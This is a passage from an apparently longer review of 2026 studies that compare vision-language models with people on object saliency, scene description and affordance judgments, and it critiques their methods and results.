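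The choice of objects is harder to check. GPT-4o made the list, so any object it left out was never tested, even if people considered it essential. The test also excluded objects that took up more than 30% of the picture, for which a size bias might matter most.

#### When people disagree

People sometimes disagree about what matters in a scene. To estimate how certain they were about each one, the researchers repeatedly drew one person's description of each version and checked whether the top object matched the one chosen by the whole group. They then divided the scenes into quarters.

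| Certainty among people | Models' average agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 34% | 29% |
| Second quarter | 51% | 65% |
| Third quarter | 74% | 99% |
| Highest quarter | 92% | 100% |

People and models did not differ significantly on the least certain quarter of scenes. On the clearest quarter, the models were right 92% of the time, so they usually identified the most important object when it was obvious to people. The gap was largest in the second-clearest quarter. However, people's accuracy in the two clearest quarters is high partly because a scene is placed there only if people's descriptions of it agree.

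The human benchmark may have had another small advantage. The researchers appear to have split only the descriptions of the edited pictures, so they probably compared both groups' descriptions with the same ten descriptions of the original. Any oddity in those ten would have affected both groups' results in the same way and made them agree more. The models would not have had this advantage, because each supplied its own descriptions of the original.

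Random variation could also affect the biases. Wording varies more among ten strangers than across five attempts by one model, and noisier scores weaken any correlation. This could explain some of people's lower sensitivity to size, but not their greater sensitivity to the removal of a person, since noise would have weakened that correlation too.

#### Models that fill in what is missing

One scene shows the main difficulty in interpreting a low score. It contains a fishing rod and a white bird that takes up much more of the picture. When the rod was removed, some people wrote about rubbish instead of fishing equipment. The rod was the most important object for people, but not for any of the 19 models.

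In one part of the paper, Wen and colleagues attribute the example to the models' excessive reliance on size, which favoured the bird. In another, they say that models could often infer the missing object from the remaining clues, and sometimes described it as though it were still present. All three explanations lead to a low score for the rod, but they have quite different implications. Over-reliance on size and describing things that aren't there are faults, but a model that recognises fishing equipment without the rod has arguably understood the scene better than people did.

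The weak response to missing people is ambiguous in the same way. A model may mention people less often than human observers do, or it may keep mentioning them when they are no longer in the scene. Wen and colleagues don't say which is true, although it should be possible to tell from the descriptions they collected.

*Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (2026) uses the same principle and identifies two more problems. First, if several objects each make it clear what is going on, removing any one of them changes little, so they all get low scores even though they are essential together. For example, a birthday party with a cake, balloons and a banner is still a birthday party without the cake. Second, removing an object can leave a physically impossible scene, such as plates hanging in the air where a table used to be. People had checked that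 the objects were gone, but not that the result made sense. Despite these problems, the scores computed from models' descriptions predicted where people looked in a set of 40 pictures, so the models' priorities evidently overlap a good deal with human ones.

#### What the test covers

Counterfactual Semantic Saliency removes whole objects, along with their shape, texture and colour. It never sets these cues against each other, and it does not measure texture bias or responses to adversarial perturbations. Low-level saliency also differs from texture, since a plain red ball on grass stands out strongly. The study therefore can't show that the gap between people and models on scenes comes from the texture bias of early CNNs or from non-robust features, and a model could lose its texture bias or stop using non-robust features and still favour large objects.

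The figures also come from one prompt and one set of models. Just as prompts can shift a VLM's shape bias, a different prompt might change which objects a model mentions. The commercial models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and later versions could score differently. Agreement with people also dropped when the researchers took the single most probable description from each of seven downloadable models instead of five varied ones.

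Wen and colleagues also compared their scores with three kinds of map computed from the internals of one VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, which are meant to show which parts of a picture influence its answer. The maps tended to rank objects in the opposite order, with average values of τ between −0.24 and −0.34. The researchers take this as a sign that such maps are unreliable for large models. But a negative correlation is more surprising than none, because they gave each object the highest map value inside it, which should favour large objects, and large objects also tended to score highly when removed. Until someone explains the negative correlation, it is weak evidence against the maps.

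### Good descriptions based on different regions

A model could weigh objects differently from people and still describe the scene well. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, compared how well nine models from 2017 to 2025 describe scenes. Captioning systems had been approaching human scores on MS COCO since before 2022, by a standard measure of matching word sequences. But many MS COCO pictures show little more than a kitchen or a beach. The researchers therefore added 100 film stills in which people interact in complicated ways and compared them with 100 MS COCO pictures.

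One still shows a nurse giving a boy an injection. People wrote that the boy was laughing and yelping with pain while the nurse chuckled. The 2017 system described a boy in a baseball hat and a man. A 2024 model described a medical professional giving an injection to a young patient who seemed to be reacting energetically.

For each picture, 20 people wrote descriptions and 50 others voted for the best. The winner became the standard, and the researchers again used embeddings to measure how close the other descriptions came to it. In this study they checked the embedding scores against human ratings, which agreed more closely with those scores than with an older automatic measure.

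On the film stills, the four older systems scored well below the worst-ranked human descriptions. The five recent models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, scored about as well as the best-ranked human descriptions, and they did as well on the stills as on the simpler pictures. Unlike the older systems, they almost never overlooked relevant objects, misnamed them or described objects that weren't there.

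One type of error remained in recent models, which occasionally relied on different regions of a picture from people. To find which third of each picture models and people relied on most, the researchers covered each third in turn with a black mask and measured how much the descriptions changed, both for models and for another 60 people. The test is coarse because it compares a model with people on only three numbers per picture, and two unrelated sets of three numbers will correlate at 0.9 or more, positively or negatively, over a quarter of the time.

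This result qualifies the removal experiment, which gave the models the same request. Wen and colleagues found that people's and models' descriptions change differently when something disappears, which doesn't imply that the models describe intact scenes poorly. Eckstein is an author of both papers and of the 2017 experiment, so an independent group has yet to confirm this line of work.

### Questions about what one could do in a scene

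People can tell more from a photograph than what is happening, such as where they might sit down or whether the place would be noisy. Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) gave 15 such tasks to 18 VLMs and 2,043 people in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*. They used 40 photographs that had never been public, so no model could have trained on them.

The tasks fall into five groups: general knowledge, affordances, sensory experience, feelings about the place, and what might happen next. General knowledge includes naming the type of place and listing the objects. Affordances are the actions a scene makes possible, such as walking through it or sitting down.

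Many of these questions have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how far a model's answers fell outside the normal range of human ones. They again used distances between embeddings:

human-calibrated distance = (d − L) / (U − L)

Here d is the typical distance between the model's answers and people's answers for a picture. L is the typical distance between one person's answer and the average of the others', and U is the distance that only 5% of answers about different pictures exceed. If L = 0.2, U = 0.7 and d = 0.3, the score is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. A model that scores 0 is as close to people as they are to one another. If it scores above 1, its answer resembles people's less than an answer about a different picture normally would. If it scores below 0, it is closer to the average answer than individual people are, which can happen when a model gives very typical answers.

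When given the same instructions as people, the models averaged 0.18 on general knowledge. The second column shows how much further they were from people on the other groups.

| Group of tasks | Added distance | Scores above 1 | Scores below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | – | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| Affordances | 0.17 | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Sensory experience | 0.16 | 8.6% | 37.4% |
| Feelings | 0.11 (not significant) | 4.9% | 40.7% |
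| Future events | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.2% | 54.7% |

Better prompts brought the models closer to people on the last three groups but made no detectable difference for affordances. The sensory deficit disappeared when the analysis accounted for model family and release date, but the affordance deficit remained.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that newer models were no better at affordances, but the evidence is weak. The estimated trend was towards improvement, and its confidence interval only just included zero. The newest models in the study were from the generation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, older than those in the removal experiment.

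#### Looking for the cause of the affordance gap

The researchers tested six explanations. Prompt length didn't differ between groups of tasks. The models' answers were no more hesitant about affordances than about other things, and they weren't unusually generic, as the low share of negative scores shows.

Another possibility was that the vision encoder lost the layout of the scene. To test this, one of the researchers described the layout of each photograph in words, with distances, and gave six models the text instead of the picture. The text should have helped if poor vision were the problem, but the average gap between the models' answers and people's on the sitting and walking tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.22. People who had only the text scored 0.11 on the same measure. They did nearly as well as with the picture when choosing a seat (0.04) but noticeably worse when giving directions (0.18),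 so the text was a fair substitute for the picture only in the seating task.

Telling the models that they were standing at the camera and facing into the scene helped them slightly, mainly with sitting. This supports the idea that the models don't automatically take the viewpoint of someone in the picture. But the overall improvement was only 0.007, far too small to close the gap.

The last explanation is that people seldom write down what is obvious, so few captions in the training text mention, for example, that one can sit on a chair. In two collections of 12 million captions each, words about possible actions were only slightly rarer than words about feelings. But the captions hardly ever used "you" to address the reader, while sentences from the instruction site WikiHow did so constantly. This comparison is extreme because instructions are nearly always written to the reader, and it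 doesn't show that more sentences of this kind would help a model.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that some knowledge of scenes may require moving about in three dimensions. Their results are compatible with this, but they didn't train any model with such experience. Their measure also captures how similar an answer is to people's, not whether it is right, so a model that directs a blind walker safely around a table by an unusual route would score badly. The models wrote about 56 words on average and people wrote 14, which may have increased the distances generally. This can't explain why affordances stood out, because length didn't differ between the affordance group and the rest.

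*SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model's answers are correct. It has VLMs predict how a scene would change if an object were moved or removed. In its failure analysis, models focused on conspicuous foreground objects and misjudged depth and distance. When predicting the effect of moving an object, they sometimes left behind things that were attached to it. When predicting the effect of removing one, they tended to treat it as the only thing blocking the view and overlooked other obstructions.
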